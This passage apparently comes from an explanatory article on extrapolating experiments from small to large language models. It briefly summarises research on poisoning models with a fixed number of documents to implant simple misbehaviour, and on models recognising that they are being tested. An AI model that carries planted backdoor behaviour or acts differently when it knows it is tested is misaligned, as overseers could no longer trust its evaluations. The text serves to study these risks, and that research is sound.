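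An earlier pretraining experiment could not have shown this because it trained every model on the same amount of text, so a fixed percentage of documents was also a fixed number. Souly and colleagues also trained their smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more text from that of more parameters. Researchers would have found the right answer with small models earlier if they had varied the amount of text and counted documents.

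The result covers only simple kinds of misbehavior. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex kinds would take more documents, or whether the effect would survive later safety training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### Which trends deserve trust

Extrapolation works best for quantities that change smoothly with model size and that researchers can measure at every size. Loss and attention scores meet both conditions. Accuracy on whole tasks often meets neither, since it can stay near zero across the small models and then rise quickly. The signal for recognizing tests exists at every size Manek tried but doesn't change smoothly.

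Even a smooth trend needs testing. Researchers can fit a curve to smaller models, record its prediction for the largest model they can train, and then train that model, as Wortsman and colleagues did. They can also fit more than one plausible curve and compare the predictions. In the Steerling-8B project, the two predictions for overlap differed by a factor of more than three, which suggested that neither was reliable.

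If no small model has an ability, researchers can't extrapolate from small models to predict how it develops in larger ones. For example, a TinyStories model would fail to recognize that it is being tested whether larger models gained that ability gradually or all at once. Researchers have to study a model that has the ability, though they may be able to fine-tune an existing open-weight model instead of paying to train one from scratch.
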